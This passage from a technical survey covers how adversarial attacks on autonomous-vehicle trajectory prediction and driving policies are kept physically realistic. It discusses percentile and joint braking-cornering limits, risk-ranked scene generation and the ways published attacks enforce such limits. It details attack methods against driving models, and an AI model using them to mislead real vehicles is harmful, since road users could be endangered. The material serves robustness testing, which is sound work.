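| All speeds | 100,000 | 0.49 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² | 1.0% |

The pooled limit of 2.8 m/s² excludes 1,000 values, about 900 of them from slow driving. Above 20 m/s, it excludes almost nothing and could allow an attack to use braking more than twice as hard as the 99th percentile for that speed group.

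Setting one limit per speed group makes the limit jump at the group boundaries. In the example, a car at 9.9 m/s may brake at up to 3.7 m/s², but a car at 10.1 m/s may brake at only 2.3 m/s². Interpolating between the midpoints of neighbouring groups removes the jump. Looking up the limit by the recorded speed rather than the altered speed is also safer, because an attack could otherwise slow the car slightly to get a looser limit.

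Grouping by manoeuvre needs a rule that does not depend on the quantity being limited. A group defined as "hard braking", for example, would get a loose braking limit because it contains all the hard braking by definition. Bosetti and colleagues used the shape of the road. They counted a place as free of tight bends if the car met no bend with a radius under 300 m within ten seconds before or after it. On their route, this rule gave almost the same percentiles as selecting speeds above 70 km/h, so using both conditions might have added little.

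Quantile regression avoids groups altogether by fitting the limit as a smooth function of speed, or of several variables at once. For a limit q(v) at speed v and a chosen level τ, it minimises the sum of the following penalty over all recorded values a:

penalty = τ · (a − q(v)) if a is above q(v)

penalty = (1 − τ) · (q(v) − a) if a is below q(v)

At τ = 0.99, the loss function penalizes a value above the curve 99 times as heavily as one equally far below it. Raising the curve slightly lowers the loss by τ per unit for every value above it and raises the loss by 1 − τ per unit for every value below. The two effects balance when 99% of the values lie below the curve, which makes it the 99th percentile. A straight line would be a poor choice for q(v) because acceleration and steering are strongest at medium speed, but a flexible curve or a set of decision trees can follow the rise and fall.

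### Joint limits on braking and cornering

How hard a driver brakes depends on how hard the car is cornering, as well as on its speed. One reason is that the tyres have a limit on braking and cornering combined, called the friction circle. Racing software often uses an ellipse instead of a circle. *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing* (2026) explains that an ellipse better represents the car's different stability along and across its direction of travel.

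Experienced racing drivers use this region up to its edge, but ordinary drivers stay far inside it. According to *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024), ordinary drivers travelling faster than 50 km/h find lateral accelerations above 4 m/s² unpleasant and avoid them.

Drivers also avoid combining strong braking with strong cornering, and mostly brake before they steer. When Bosetti and colleagues plotted the two against each other, the contour around 99.9% of driving time was mushroom-shaped. Drivers cornered at up to 4 m/s² while pressing the accelerator, but lateral acceleration stayed below about 0.5 m/s² while they were braking.

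The team approximated each trip's region with a diamond. Its corners for the median trip were 4.5 m/s² for cornering, 3.9 m/s² for braking and 3.1 m/s² for speeding up. As a joint limit on braking and cornering, this becomes

|a_lat| / 4.5 + braking / 3.9 ≤ 1

The table shows how much braking different rules allow in a car that is already cornering at 3 m/s².

| Rule | Braking allowed at 3 m/s² of cornering |
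|---|---|
| Friction circle on a dry road | 9.3 m/s² |
| Separate limits of 3.9 and 4.5 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| Ellipse through the same two limits | 2.9 m/s² |
| Diamond through the same two limits | 1.3 m/s² |

Separate limits form a rectangle with twice the area of the diamond, so half of the combinations they permit lie outside the diamond. At the corner of the rectangle, the car brakes at 3.9 m/s² while cornering at 4.5 m/s². The combined acceleration is 6 m/s², which a dry road can easily supply, so a physics check would not reject this combination.

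The Shanghai data support the narrower shape, the diamond. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found a four-sided region there too, and concluded that ordinary driving never fills a circle. The region's edges bent slightly inwards on the braking side, so the diamond is probably still a little too large.

Sorting time steps by how hard the car is braking, then taking a percentile of lateral acceleration in each group, can produce unrealistic joint limits. In the same data, this percentile rises with braking, although hard braking and hard cornering rarely occur together. Suppose that lateral acceleration exceeds 2 m/s² in 1% of 900,000 gentle-braking steps and in 5% of 1,000 hard-braking steps. That is only 50 steps with hard braking, against 9,000 with gentle braking, yet the 99th percentile is higher in the hard-braking group. The resulting limits would allow the most cornering when the car brakes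 hardest.

A joint limit should therefore reflect how often each combination occurs across all driving. One way is to calculate the left-hand side of the diamond formula for every time step and take a percentile of the results. If the 99th percentile is 0.6, the diamond shrinks to 60% of its size. Estimating this percentile also takes less data than estimating the whole two-dimensional shape.

The region changes with speed as well. It was largest between 5 and 15 m/s on the Italian route and then shrank. For lateral acceleration, Bosetti and colleagues fitted an upper envelope that simplifies to

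a_lat = 5.2 / √(1 + (v/14.8)⁴)

The formula gives 4.8 m/s² at 10 m/s and 2.5 m/s² at 20 m/s. At 50 km/h it gives 3.9 m/s², close to the comfort threshold of 4 m/s² mentioned above. The formula fails on motorways, where people take wide bends without slowing down. A car at 130 km/h in a bend with a radius of 600 m has a lateral acceleration of 2.2 m/s², but the formula would allow only 0.9 m/s².

### Every condition leaves less data in the tail

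The SHRP 2 summaries of Beale and Ali cover 34.4 million miles, but 315,000 of those miles, less than 1%, are for drivers aged 16 to 19 on roads with a 65 mph limit. Only 78,000 of the 315,000 miles have a measured time gap to the car ahead.

Prediction datasets are much smaller to begin with. Splitting the roughly 113 values in L-GAP's 0.5% tail by three speed groups and three manoeuvres would leave about 13 in each of the nine cells, fewer than a single episode of hard braking can supply.

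Joint limits also require more data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues added values in batches of 100,000 until the estimated distribution stopped changing noticeably. This took 2.3 million values for acceleration along the direction of travel, 4.5 million for lateral acceleration and 7.4 million for the two together. At ten values a second, 7.4 million is about 206 hours of driving. The test measured the whole distribution, so a stable estimate of its far tail could take more data.

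Recording errors are spread unevenly across the groups, but the percentile has to exclude more values than there are errors in every group. Curvature is unreliable near standstill, for example, so a limit for slow cars can fail even when the pooled limit looks sound. Most datasets can probably support only a few broad speed groups, each with a joint limit on braking and cornering. Quantile regression lets neighbouring groups share data, but the fitted curve will still be a guess where few people braked hard.

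### Ranking the risk of a whole scene

Limits on one car's controls do not account for the traffic around it. Braking at 3 m/s², for example, is harmless on an empty road but dangerous with a lorry close behind. An alternative is to rank a scene by its risk relative to what usually happens in the same situation. In *How corner is a corner case?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, and built a generator that produces traffic at a requested level of risk.

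Their measure of risk is post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle occupying a patch of road and another occupying the same patch. A gap of zero means that the two vehicles overlap. For each scene, they take the smallest gap between the ego vehicle and any other vehicle over the next seven seconds, capped at four seconds. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take the last 0.96 s of every vehicle's motion, the recent history H.
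2. Estimate, with a neural network trained on recorded traffic, how the smallest gap is distributed over the futures that could naturally follow H. Call this cumulative distribution F_H.
3. Turn the requested risk percentile p into a target gap, F_H⁻¹(1 − p). At p = 0.9, only about 10% of natural futures would have a smaller gap.
4. Generate a future with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and steer the last steps towards the target gap.

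The percentile depends heavily on the situation. In recorded scenes with three to five vehicles, 32% of futures had a gap of one second or less, compared with 61% in scenes with nine or more vehicles. A one-second gap is therefore fairly risky in light traffic but slightly safer than usual in dense traffic.

The team made 1,440 requests, covering 96 histories, five percentiles and three random starts. The generated scene was within 0.05 of the requested percentile in 1,422 of them, or 98.75%. With steering switched off, the same model met only 25% of requests, and generators from earlier work met 13 to 16%.

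The same neural network sets the targets and evaluates the results, so the 98.75% measures how well the generator hits its targets but not whether those targets are right. Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore tested the network separately on 11,649 recorded scenes. Its probabilities were off by at most about 0.01 at the risky end but by up to 0.08 at the calm end, above the 0.05 tolerance. They also tried a quantile regression forest, a set of decision trees that estimates percentiles. It was even better calibrated at the risky end, but its estimates followed individual scenes much less closely.

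The method ranks risk, not control values, so it can't replace limits on acceleration and curvature. The calmest requests (p = 0.1) produced hard braking most often, apparently because vehicles had to open up unusually large gaps. Braking exceeded 4 m/s² in 0.48% of the values generated at p = 0.1, compared with 0.15% at p = 0.9 and 0.12% in the recordings. Accelerations above 8 m/s², which the team classes as implausible, made up 0.23% of values at p = 0.1 and 0.01% in the recordings.

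However, the definition itself would work for a budget, because it accepts any single number for which risk increases as the number rises or falls. The team also met 98.6% of requests for time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. An attack study could use the hardest braking over the next few seconds and measure how rare that braking is after the same history, though nobody seems to have tried this.

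An earlier generator by Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) also took a quantile of risk as its input. According to Liu, Zhou and colleagues, it searched simulated car-following scenarios for one at that quantile. The quantile ranks a scenario among all those the simulation can produce, so it depends on how the designers set up the simulation, not on what happened before a particular moment.

### Reasonably foreseeable ranges

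Safety regulation raises a similar question about how rare an event a test should include. UN Regulation No. 157 requires that an automated lane keeping system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", without putting numbers on either term. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, define foreseeable scenarios by how often a vehicle would meet anything more extreme:

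n · (1 − P) = ε

Here n is how many times per hour a type of scenario occurs, P is the share of its cases inside the chosen range, and ε is the accepted number of cases per hour outside it. Suppose ε is 0.001, or one case in 1,000 hours. If other cars cut in twice an hour, the range must cover 99.95% of cut-ins, but 95% is enough for a scenario that occurs once in 50 hours. Using a fixed 99th percentile would give both scenarios the same coverage.

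Earlier work by Nakamura and colleagues and by Muslim and colleagues fitted standard distributions to each scenario parameter and kept a range covering, for example, 99% of the probability. De Gelder and Op den Camp place a small bell curve on every recorded case and add the curves up, which avoids assuming a shape for the distribution or treating the parameters as independent. When there are several parameters, many combinations of ranges usually still cover the same probability, because one range can be wider if another is narrower, so somebody has to choose among them.

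Their second method deals with sparse tails. It uses only the values above a threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. Extreme value theory shows that this shape fits most distributions if the threshold is high enough. Suppose drivers brake harder than 3 m/s² in 5% of the two cut-ins per hour, and the excess follows the simplest version of the distribution, an exponential one, with a mean of 0.8 m/s². Then

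2 · 0.05 · e^(−z/0.8) = 0.001

The solution is z = 3.7, so the limit is 6.7 m/s². The method can give this limit even if the data contain no braking that hard, which is useful when grouping leaves few extreme values in each group. But it is sensitive to tracking errors, because the fit uses the values that errors are most likely to affect.

The ranges cover parameters of a whole scenario, such as the initial speed or gap, and don't limit acceleration at each time step. An hourly rate would still be a good way to state a control limit, because "braking that drivers exceed once in ten hours" means the same at 2 Hz and 10 Hz, apart from the effects of smoothing. A percentile over time steps has to be converted between the two rates.

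### Learned traffic models in place of explicit limits

Another approach replaces numerical limits with a model trained on recorded traffic. The attack searches for dangerous scenes but is penalized for motion that is improbable under the model. STRIVE (Rempe et al., 2022) compresses traffic scenes into short codes, then searches for codes that produce a collision with the ego vehicle while remaining likely under the model.

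In their AdvDO paper, Cao and colleagues objected that such codes may not correspond to real traffic, and reported that STRIVE produced cars driving on the wrong side of the road. They called this a fundamental limitation, because existing datasets consist almost entirely of safe driving. A model trained on them has few examples from which to learn which dangerous scenes are realistic.

Newer evidence supports the objection for STRIVE. Liu, Zhou and colleagues retrained its traffic model on highD and used it to generate scenes without any attack. At least one vehicle crossed the outer edge of the road in 75% of these scenes, compared with 6% for their own generator. STRIVE's training penalises only the ego vehicle for leaving the road, and their check was strict, but many violations remained even with a tolerance of half a metre.

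Scenes from STRIVE's model and two other learned models in the comparison contained no braking harder than 4 m/s², although such braking made up 0.12% of the recordings. Learned models can evidently reproduce typical driving but miss rare hard braking. A budget based on one of them might allow a car to drive in unrealistic places while ruling out realistic hard braking.

Diffusion models have since improved on STRIVE. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, start from a diffusion model of ordinary traffic and add a small push u towards a collision at each step of the generation. The penalty is

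average of ∫ ½ · ‖u(t) / g(t)‖² dt

Here t indexes the denoising steps, not driving time, and g is the amount of random noise the model adds at each step. The penalty equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the altered traffic and ordinary traffic. A push that is small relative to the noise adds little to the penalty, because the random noise alone could have produced a similar scene.

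On nuScenes, this method caused a collision in 60% of scenes, compared with 51% for STRIVE. Vehicles left the road in 0.14% of runs instead of 3.31%, and a realism score based on speeds and accelerations rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The off-road figures suggest that the problem Cao and colleagues described is not inherent in learned models. The realism score is weaker evidence because it compares overall distributions, which a single impossible jolt would hardly change.

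Besides its learned model, the method has an explicit term for physical constraints and traffic rules. When Guo and colleagues removed this term in a separate test, the collision rate rose from 51% to 88%, but vehicles left the road in 1.44% of runs instead of 0.10%, and realism fell slightly. So even a good traffic model needed explicit rules to keep the attack plausible.

Penalties are also harder to interpret than limits. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) scores how natural a scenario is by its log-likelihood under a distribution estimated from real data, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A reader can't tell from that score or from a penalty weight how hard a car may brake, and both change when someone retrains the model. The reward for causing a collision can also outweigh a large penalty, whereas a limit of 4 m/s² holds however much damage an attack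 could do by exceeding it.

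## Applying the limits inside the attack

A limit keeps an attack realistic only if the search for the worst change enforces it. The main attacks on prediction models clip each control value to its allowed range, scale down the whole change by a single factor until every limit holds, or add a penalty for exceeding the limits to the objective. The same 2 m/s² limit can therefore hold exactly in one attack, hold only for some recordings in another, and not hold at all in a third.

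### The combined rule and one step by hand

In 2025, Schumann and colleagues clipped the control values. Their rule for the change in acceleration, δ_a, has a counterpart for the change in curvature, δ_κ, and both apply at every time step:

max(−2, a_min − a) ≤ δ_a ≤ min(2, a_max − a)

max(−0.05, −0.2 − κ) ≤ δ_κ ≤ min(0.05, 0.2 − κ)

In each bracket, the relative limit comes first and the room left before the absolute limit second.

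Suppose a_min is −6 m/s² and a_max is 3 m/s², and at one moment of a slow, tight turn the recorded values are a = 1.5 m/s² and κ = 0.17 1/m. The attack has already changed them by 1.3 m/s² and 0.02 1/m. One iteration then runs as follows:

1. The gradient, which is the rate at which the prediction error grows with each control value, suggests adding another 0.4 m/s² and 0.025 1/m. The proposed changes are now 1.7 m/s² and 0.045 1/m.
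2. The rule allows δ_a from −2 to 1.5 m/s² and δ_κ from −0.05 to 0.03 1/m.
3. Both proposals are too large, so the attack cuts them to 1.5 m/s² and 0.03 1/m. The car now accelerates at exactly 3 m/s² with a curvature of exactly 0.2 1/m.

Both proposed changes satisfied the relative limits but violated the absolute limits. On a straight stretch with a = −1 m/s² and κ = 0, the same changes would have satisfied both.

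Clipping each value separately gives the nearest permitted point because the limits form a box. Separate clipping can fail to enforce a joint limit on braking and cornering. For example, the diamond-shaped limit fitted to the Italian drivers rules out braking at 3 m/s² while cornering at 3 m/s², but separate clipping would leave both values unchanged because each is within its own maximum.

The curvature allowed by a limit on lateral acceleration also depends on speed, which the attack alters. With a limit of 3 m/s², a car at 10 m/s may have a curvature of up to 0.030 1/m, but if earlier changes have raised its speed to 11 m/s, the maximum falls to 0.025 1/m. The attack therefore has to go through the path in order and compute each curvature limit from the altered speed.

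Clipping keeps every control value within its limits, but the attack may never reach them. Schumann and colleagues started with a step size of 0.01 and reduced it by 1% in each of 100 iterations, so the step sizes add up to 0.63. If each step is the step size times the gradient, an acceleration moves by the full 2 m/s² only if its gradient averages at least 3.2 m of error per m/s². A model can look robust because the steps were too small, and counting how many control values end up at a limit helps to detect this.

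### Shrinking the whole change

The search attack of Zhang and colleagues changes positions, and clipping positions would not keep accelerations within bounds. In each iteration, the attack therefore multiplies the entire change Δ by the largest factor θ between 0 and 1 for which the recorded path plus θ · Δ meets every limit. It checks the limits over the altered stretch and three recorded positions on either side, so that the joins are also drivable.

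Scaling the whole change by a common factor preserves its shape, but the step that needs the largest proportional reduction determines the factor for every step. Suppose a change would add 0.5, 1 and 4 m/s² at three steps, and the limits allow an addition of up to 2 m/s² at each. Clipping reduces only the third value, giving 0.5, 1 and 2 m/s², while scaling multiplies all three by 0.5, giving 0.25, 0.5 and 2 m/s².

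The guarantee also requires the recorded drive to stay within the limits. Otherwise, even θ = 0 is not allowed. On nuScenes, the limit on acceleration was about 2.6 m/s², so where a driver accelerated at 3 m/s² and the attack would add more, no value of θ works. An ordinary turn at a junction causes the same problem because it exceeds the attack's limit on lateral acceleration. Clipping also has this problem when the absolute limits are strict, but only at the affected step, where the widening rule can solve it.

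Cao and colleagues tested a corrected version of the search attack. They replaced the limits from dataset statistics with AdvSim's fixed values and limited curvature instead of the rate at which the heading changes. This cut the share of paths that broke the curvature limit from 9 to 14%, depending on the prediction model, to zero, but the attack then barely increased the prediction error. This may be partly because the attack scales the whole change by a common factor, so one tight curve is enough to shrink all of it.

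### Penalties and barriers

A penalty lets the attack exceed a limit at a price. AdvDO uses one for how far the altered path strays from the original. With d as the distance between the two paths and ε as a tolerance of 1 m, it is

penalty = d/ε − S(d/ε) + 0.5, where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Cao and colleagues call this soft clipping, but the function has no threshold at the tolerance. It rises almost in a straight line, from 0 at 0 m to 0.77 at 1 m and 1.62 at 2 m. They gave it a weight of 0.1, so going from 1 m to 2 m adds 0.085 to the penalty. If that extra metre adds more than 8.5 cm to the average prediction error, it improves the attack's overall score.

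AdvDO's penalty on speed, heading, acceleration and curvature has a further problem. It uses the same function with z = (x − lower limit)/(upper limit − lower limit). For acceleration limits of ±2 m/s², the penalty is 0.77 at 2 m/s², 0 at −2 m/s² and −0.77 at −6 m/s², so the formula as printed rewards braking far beyond the limit. The code may differ. AdvDO also clips its control actions to hard limits during projected gradient descent, and this clipping is what guarantees that they stay within those limits.

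Schumann and colleagues needed a different tool for their position limit. A car's position depends on every earlier control action, so no simple box of control values corresponds to "within 0.9 m of the recording". They added a logarithmic barrier to the objective:

barrier = −ln(d_max − d)

Here d is the distance from the recording and d_max is the position limit. The barrier rises from 0.1 at d = 0 to 2.3 at 0.8 m, and goes to infinity at the 0.9 m limit. A large step could still move a position past the limit, so the attack halves its step size until every position is inside. If a position is 0.85 m from the recording and the next step would move it another 0.16 m away, half a step would take it to 0.93 m, which is too far, and a quarter step would take it to 0.89 m. The next iteration starts again with the full step size.

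The halving enforces the limit because the attack starts from the unchanged recording, which is certainly within it. But the barrier pushes back at every distance, so the attack usually stops short of the limit. The team averages the barrier over the twelve observed positions. If moving one position outwards adds 1 m of prediction error per metre, the attack stops at 0.82 m, compared with 0.48 m if it adds only 0.2 m. In other fields, optimisation methods with such barriers gradually reduce the barrier's weight so that the solution can approach the limit.

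| Mechanism | Guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping control values | Every control value is within its limits | Position and the change between steps remain free |
| Shrinking the whole change | All limits hold if the recording itself meets them | One tight step weakens the whole attack, and some recordings have no solution |
| Soft penalty | None | A large enough gain in prediction error outweighs it |
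| Logarithmic barrier with step halving | The position limit holds in every iteration | The attack stops short of the limit, and one position near the limit slows down all the others |

### Position limits and lane width

The usual position limits equal the free space on each side of a centred car:

position limit = (lane width − car width) / 2

For a car 1.7 m wide, this gives 0.9 m in a 3.5 m lane, as in Schumann and colleagues, and 1 m in a 3.7 m lane, as in Zhang and colleagues. Cao and colleagues also use 1 m but describe it as half the lane width, which would be 1.85 m in a 3.7 m lane.

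The formula assumes a narrow car pointing straight ahead. A lorry 2.5 m wide has only 0.5 m of room on each side in a 3.5 m lane. A car 4.5 m long turned by 5° takes up about 2.1 m of width instead of 1.7 m, so it loses 0.2 m on each side. The formula also doesn't account for other traffic, so a path that stays in its lane can still hit a parked car. AdvDO adds a separate penalty that grows as the altered path approaches other vehicles.

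Lane width justifies a limit on sideways movement only. A car moved 0.9 m forward stays in its lane and, at 10 m/s, arrives just 0.09 s early. Schumann and colleagues therefore distinguish two distances. The first is between each altered position and the recorded position at the same moment. The second is the shortest distance from the altered position to any part of the recorded path. If a car follows its recorded path exactly but is 3 m behind its recorded position, the first distance is 3 m and the second is zero.

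Measuring from the path gives the attack more freedom to brake and accelerate, which is realistic because drivers vary their timing more than their line. But timing can determine whether a manoeuvre is safe. A car that turned left well ahead of an oncoming vehicle may cause a collision if it follows the same line a second later. As a compromise, Schumann and colleagues tested a version that measures from the path everywhere and also applies the same-moment limit at the last observed position, where the forecast begins.

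This compromise should have been looser, but it produced smaller changes. In the attack on average error, without limits on the future, the largest shift averaged 0.53 m, compared with 0.84 m when every position had to match its own moment. The nominal limit was 0.9 m in both cases. The team attributes the smaller changes to the two barriers that now apply to the last position, which also restrain the earlier positions through the equations of motion.

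### Which limit stops the car first

Over the 1.2 s observed in the 2025 experiments, a constant extra acceleration of 2 m/s² puts a car ½ · 2 · 1.2² = 1.44 m ahead of its recorded position. The car reaches a same-moment limit of 0.9 m after 0.95 s. To stay within 0.9 m for the full 1.2 s, the constant extra acceleration can be at most 1.25 m/s², so the relative limit of 2 m/s² is never reached.

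In 2026, Schumann and colleagues used the same type of attack with position limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m. The table shows how much each limit would restrict a constant extra acceleration if each limit were applied at the same moment.

| Position limit | Time until an extra 2 m/s² reaches it | Largest constant extra acceleration over 1.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.50 s | 0.35 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0.71 s | 0.69 m/s² |
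| 0.9 m | 0.95 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| 1 m | 1.00 s | 1.39 m/s² |

For steering, the position limit becomes the tighter constraint even sooner. At 10 m/s, a curvature change of 0.05 1/m adds 5 m/s² of lateral acceleration, four times what a 0.9 m limit allows over 1.2 s. A longer observed window also makes the position limit stricter, because the displacement from a given acceleration grows with the square of the time. Two studies with identical limits but different windows therefore have different effective budgets.

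The measured results fit this calculation. In 2025, Schumann and colleagues attacked the average error without limiting the future. The largest shift averaged 0.84 m, close to the 0.9 m limit, and the mean size of the acceleration rose only from 0.5 to 1.7 m/s².

Brief changes in acceleration can stay within the position limit. A car that adds 2 m/s² for 0.6 s and then subtracts 2 m/s² for 0.6 s ends up only 0.72 m ahead of its recorded position and back at its recorded speed.

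### Limiting the future path

To keep the original manoeuvre possible, Schumann and colleagues let the attack change the future control actions as well as the past ones. The kinematic model continues from the altered past without a break, and a barrier keeps the future positions within 0.9 m of the recorded future path. The future control actions serve to bring the car back towards its original route, within the same control limits. They cannot influence the forecast, because the prediction model uses only the past.

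The effect on the past can be large. Suppose the attack adds a constant sideways acceleration A for 1.2 s. The car is then 0.72 · A off its line and still drifting at 1.2 · A. If only the past counts, A can be 1.25 m/s², and the car can be 0.9 m off when the forecast begins. If the next 1.2 s also count, the result depends on how the car continues:

- If it steers back as hard as it steered out, it drifts by another 0.72 · A. The shift at the start of the forecast can then be at most 0.45 m.
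- If it does not steer back at all, it drifts by another 1.44 · A, and the shift can be at most 0.3 m.

Limiting the future positions reduced the largest shift in past positions from 0.84 to 0.15 m in the attack on average error, and from 0.86 to 0.46 m in the attack on final error. The 0.15 m value may be low partly because the attack halves its search step for past and future positions together whenever any future position would leave the limit.

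Cao and colleagues tried a simpler way to ensure that the car could still reach its recorded future. One version of AdvDO makes the car's position, heading and speed match the recording at the moment the forecast begins. This attack was weaker than the version that fixed the car's state at the start of the past trajectory, and it can't be used against several forecasts in a row because each one begins at a different moment.

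Limiting the future trajectory does not suit every attack goal. Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack in which the car drives into the ego vehicle while the forecast shows a safe path. The altered future must deviate from the recorded one, so they ran this attack without position limits on the future trajectory.

### Limits on the change between steps

Like other per-step limits, the combined rule does not limit jerk or steering rate. If the recorded acceleration is steady, the altered acceleration can go from 2 m/s² above it to 2 m/s² below it within 0.1 s, a jerk of 40 m/s³.

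According to *Enduring Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2025), limited coordinate precision and varying roads make it hard to steer a real car exactly along a precomputed path. An attack that relies on a precise sequence of jolts would probably lose much of its effect.

The search attack limits jerk to 3.9 m/s³ on nuScenes. With half a second between positions, that still allows the acceleration to change by almost 2 m/s² per step, so a car could alternate between speeding up and braking at nearly 1 m/s² throughout. This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found that their altered paths changed acceleration unusually often. A jerk limit restricts the size of each change but not how often changes occur. Capping the total size of all changes in acceleration over the window, for example at a percentile of the totals in recorded drives, can restrict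 both.

Adding a jerk limit J complicates the attack because the permitted range at each step depends on the step before. The obvious rule, |a(t) − a(t−1)| ≤ J · Δt for the altered acceleration, can conflict with the relative limit when the recording is noisy. Suppose J is 10 m/s³, the altered acceleration must stay within 2 m/s² of the recorded one, and the recorded acceleration jumps from 0 to 6 m/s² in 0.1 s. The altered value can be at most 2 m/s² before the jump and can rise by at most 1 m/s² during it, so it can't exceed 3 m/s² afterward, but it must be at least 4 m/s² to satisfy the relative limit.

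Limiting the change in the perturbation avoids this conflict:

|δ(t) − δ(t−1)| ≤ J · Δt

Leaving the drive unchanged always satisfies this rule. With J = 4 m/s³ at 10 Hz, the attack needs five steps to build up a change of 2 m/s². For a dozen steps, a standard quadratic optimiser can quickly find the nearest permitted set of changes, which clipping one value at a time no longer gives. The altered path still contains any jerk in the recording, so the recording needs smoothing first.

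### Rebuilding a smooth path

Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, build smoothness into the path itself. They criticise AdvDO because its altered path gradually drifts away from the original and then joins the recorded future abruptly. Their attack has two stages:

1. Search for positions that mislead the model, starting from 20 random changes and limiting each shift to 1 m, with no limits on acceleration or steering. Then add a recorded state at each end. The one at the far end is the first position of the recorded future.
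2. Drive a simulated car along these points. Every 0.2 m, it aims at a point further ahead, works out the curvature needed to reach it and turns the wheel towards that curvature no faster than a set rate. It continues until it reaches the recorded future.

The second stage uses pure pursuit, a common steering method in robotics. For a target at distance L that lies e metres to the side, the desired curvature is 2e/L². Yin and colleagues set L to twice the average speed, so a car at 10 m/s aims 20 m ahead. The lateral acceleration is then

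v² · 2e / (2v)² = e/2

A target 1 m to the side requires an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² at any speed. Under a fixed curvature limit, the acceleration would vary with speed. The maximum acceleration stayed below 1.8 m/s² in all test scenes, whereas about 10% of the paths from the search attack exceeded 6 m/s².

The method controls steering much better than speed. The simulated car drives at the average speed of the scene, and the attack samples the finished path at equal intervals. If the intervals are equal in distance, any braking in the recording is lost. A car that slowed from 10 to 5 m/s in 1.5 s would instead travel at a steady 7.5 m/s and be 0.9 m from its recorded position halfway through. Some of the prediction error could then come from the missing braking rather than the misleading shape of the path. The 1 m limit applies only in the first stage, so the rebuilt path needs its own check.

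### Closeness in place of limits

DTP-Attack abandons fixed limits during the search. Li and colleagues argue that such limits trap the search in poor solutions and that no single set suits both motorways and junctions. Their method reverses the usual task. Instead of fixing the permitted change and maximising the error, it fixes the error and minimises the change:

1. Try random paths until one misleads the model by a required amount, such as a forecast at least 2 m too far to the left.
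2. Take a random step that keeps the distance to the recorded path roughly constant.
3. Take a step straight towards the recorded path.
4. Keep each step only if the model is still misled. Otherwise, try a smaller one.

The attack repeats steps 2 to 4 until the path can get no closer to the recording. It needs only a yes or no for each path. In one example, the distance fell from 9.48 m to 1.20 m after 24 queries to the model and to 0.29 m after 2,007.

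Keeping the altered path close to the original does not limit its acceleration, curvature or jerk, or ensure that it joins the recorded future smoothly. The reported distances of 0.12 to 0.45 m are also averages, which can hide a large shift at one position. With four observed positions, an average of 0.45 m could mean that one moved by 1.8 m and the others not at all. At two positions a second, that shift requires an acceleration of 14 m/s², more than an ordinary car's tyres can provide.

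Li and colleagues apply a physical test after the search. An attack that fakes a manoeuvre succeeds only if its path misleads the model and satisfies the vehicle model from SA-Attack. Between 41% and 81% of attempts succeeded. The search never accepts a path that fails to mislead the model, so many of the other attempts may have failed because a car could not drive the path, although the search may sometimes have found no misleading path. The results for the attacks on general accuracy don't include this success rate, so they don't show how many of those paths a car could drive.

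Adding limits to this method would be simple. Step 4 already rejects paths that fail a yes-or-no test, and it could also reject paths that break a control limit. The search might then get stuck more often, which is the problem Li and colleagues set out to avoid, but every path it returned would be within the limits.

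## Limits on changes to the autonomous vehicle's own commands

Some tests change the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering without altering the surrounding traffic. They test a driving policy, the model that turns sensor data into commands at each time step. A direct attack alters the command after the policy has produced it. An input attack alters the policy's input, such as a camera image or the measured distance to another car, so that the policy produces a wrong command.

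A direct attack needs a limit on the command, because turning the wheel to full lock would make any car crash. In an input attack, the change to the input has to be realistic, but the command is a result of the test and needs no such limit. If a 5 cm error in a measured distance makes a policy brake at full force, the policy has failed, and the result should count even though drivers rarely brake that hard. The size of the command still matters, because it determines how dangerous the failure would be.

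### An input budget does not limit the command

Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, express the link between the two as an inequality:

change in command ≤ L · change in input

L is the largest factor by which the policy can amplify a change. If L were known, an input budget would also limit the change in the command. For a neural network, L is usually unknown, and it differs between policies.

In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) altered camera images to attack three models that output both steering and acceleration. For each driving video, they searched for one faint pattern that, when added to every frame, would push the model towards steering right and speeding up. The pattern could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 2 in simulated videos and 5 in real ones.

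| Model | Videos | Pixel budget | Mean steering change | Mean speed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Simulated | 2 | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | Simulated | 2 | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | Real | 5 | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

The larger pixel budget coincided with the smaller steering changes. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the budget, because MotionTransformer also uses the motion between frames, which the attack did not alter. Still, nobody could have predicted the steering changes from the pixel values.

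The team chose the pixel budgets so that people would not notice the pattern, a criterion unrelated to normal driving. The steering changes are also hard to judge physically, because 29.2° could be the angle of the front wheels or of the steering wheel. If it is the front wheels, a car with a 2.8 m wheelbase would turn with a radius of 5 m, which at 10 m/s requires an impossible 20 m/s² of lateral acceleration. If it is the steering wheel, with a steering ratio of 15 to 1, the lateral acceleration at the same speed is only 1.2 m/s². It also depends on speed, and in six of the seven simulated videos the car is stopping for a pedestrian, a red light or another car. The models only processed recorded frames, so no car carried out the commands.

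Limits on changes to a model's inputs also need units, because the same number can be a small change to one input and a large change to another. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran models on live data from a test car without letting the models control the car. The models received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the ten nearest road users, and the attack could change each number by up to 0.05. A change of 0.05 is only 5 cm for a distance in metres, but if lane curvature is in 1/m, it makes a straight road look like a bend with a radius of 20 m. The attack could even change the numbers that encode each road user's type.

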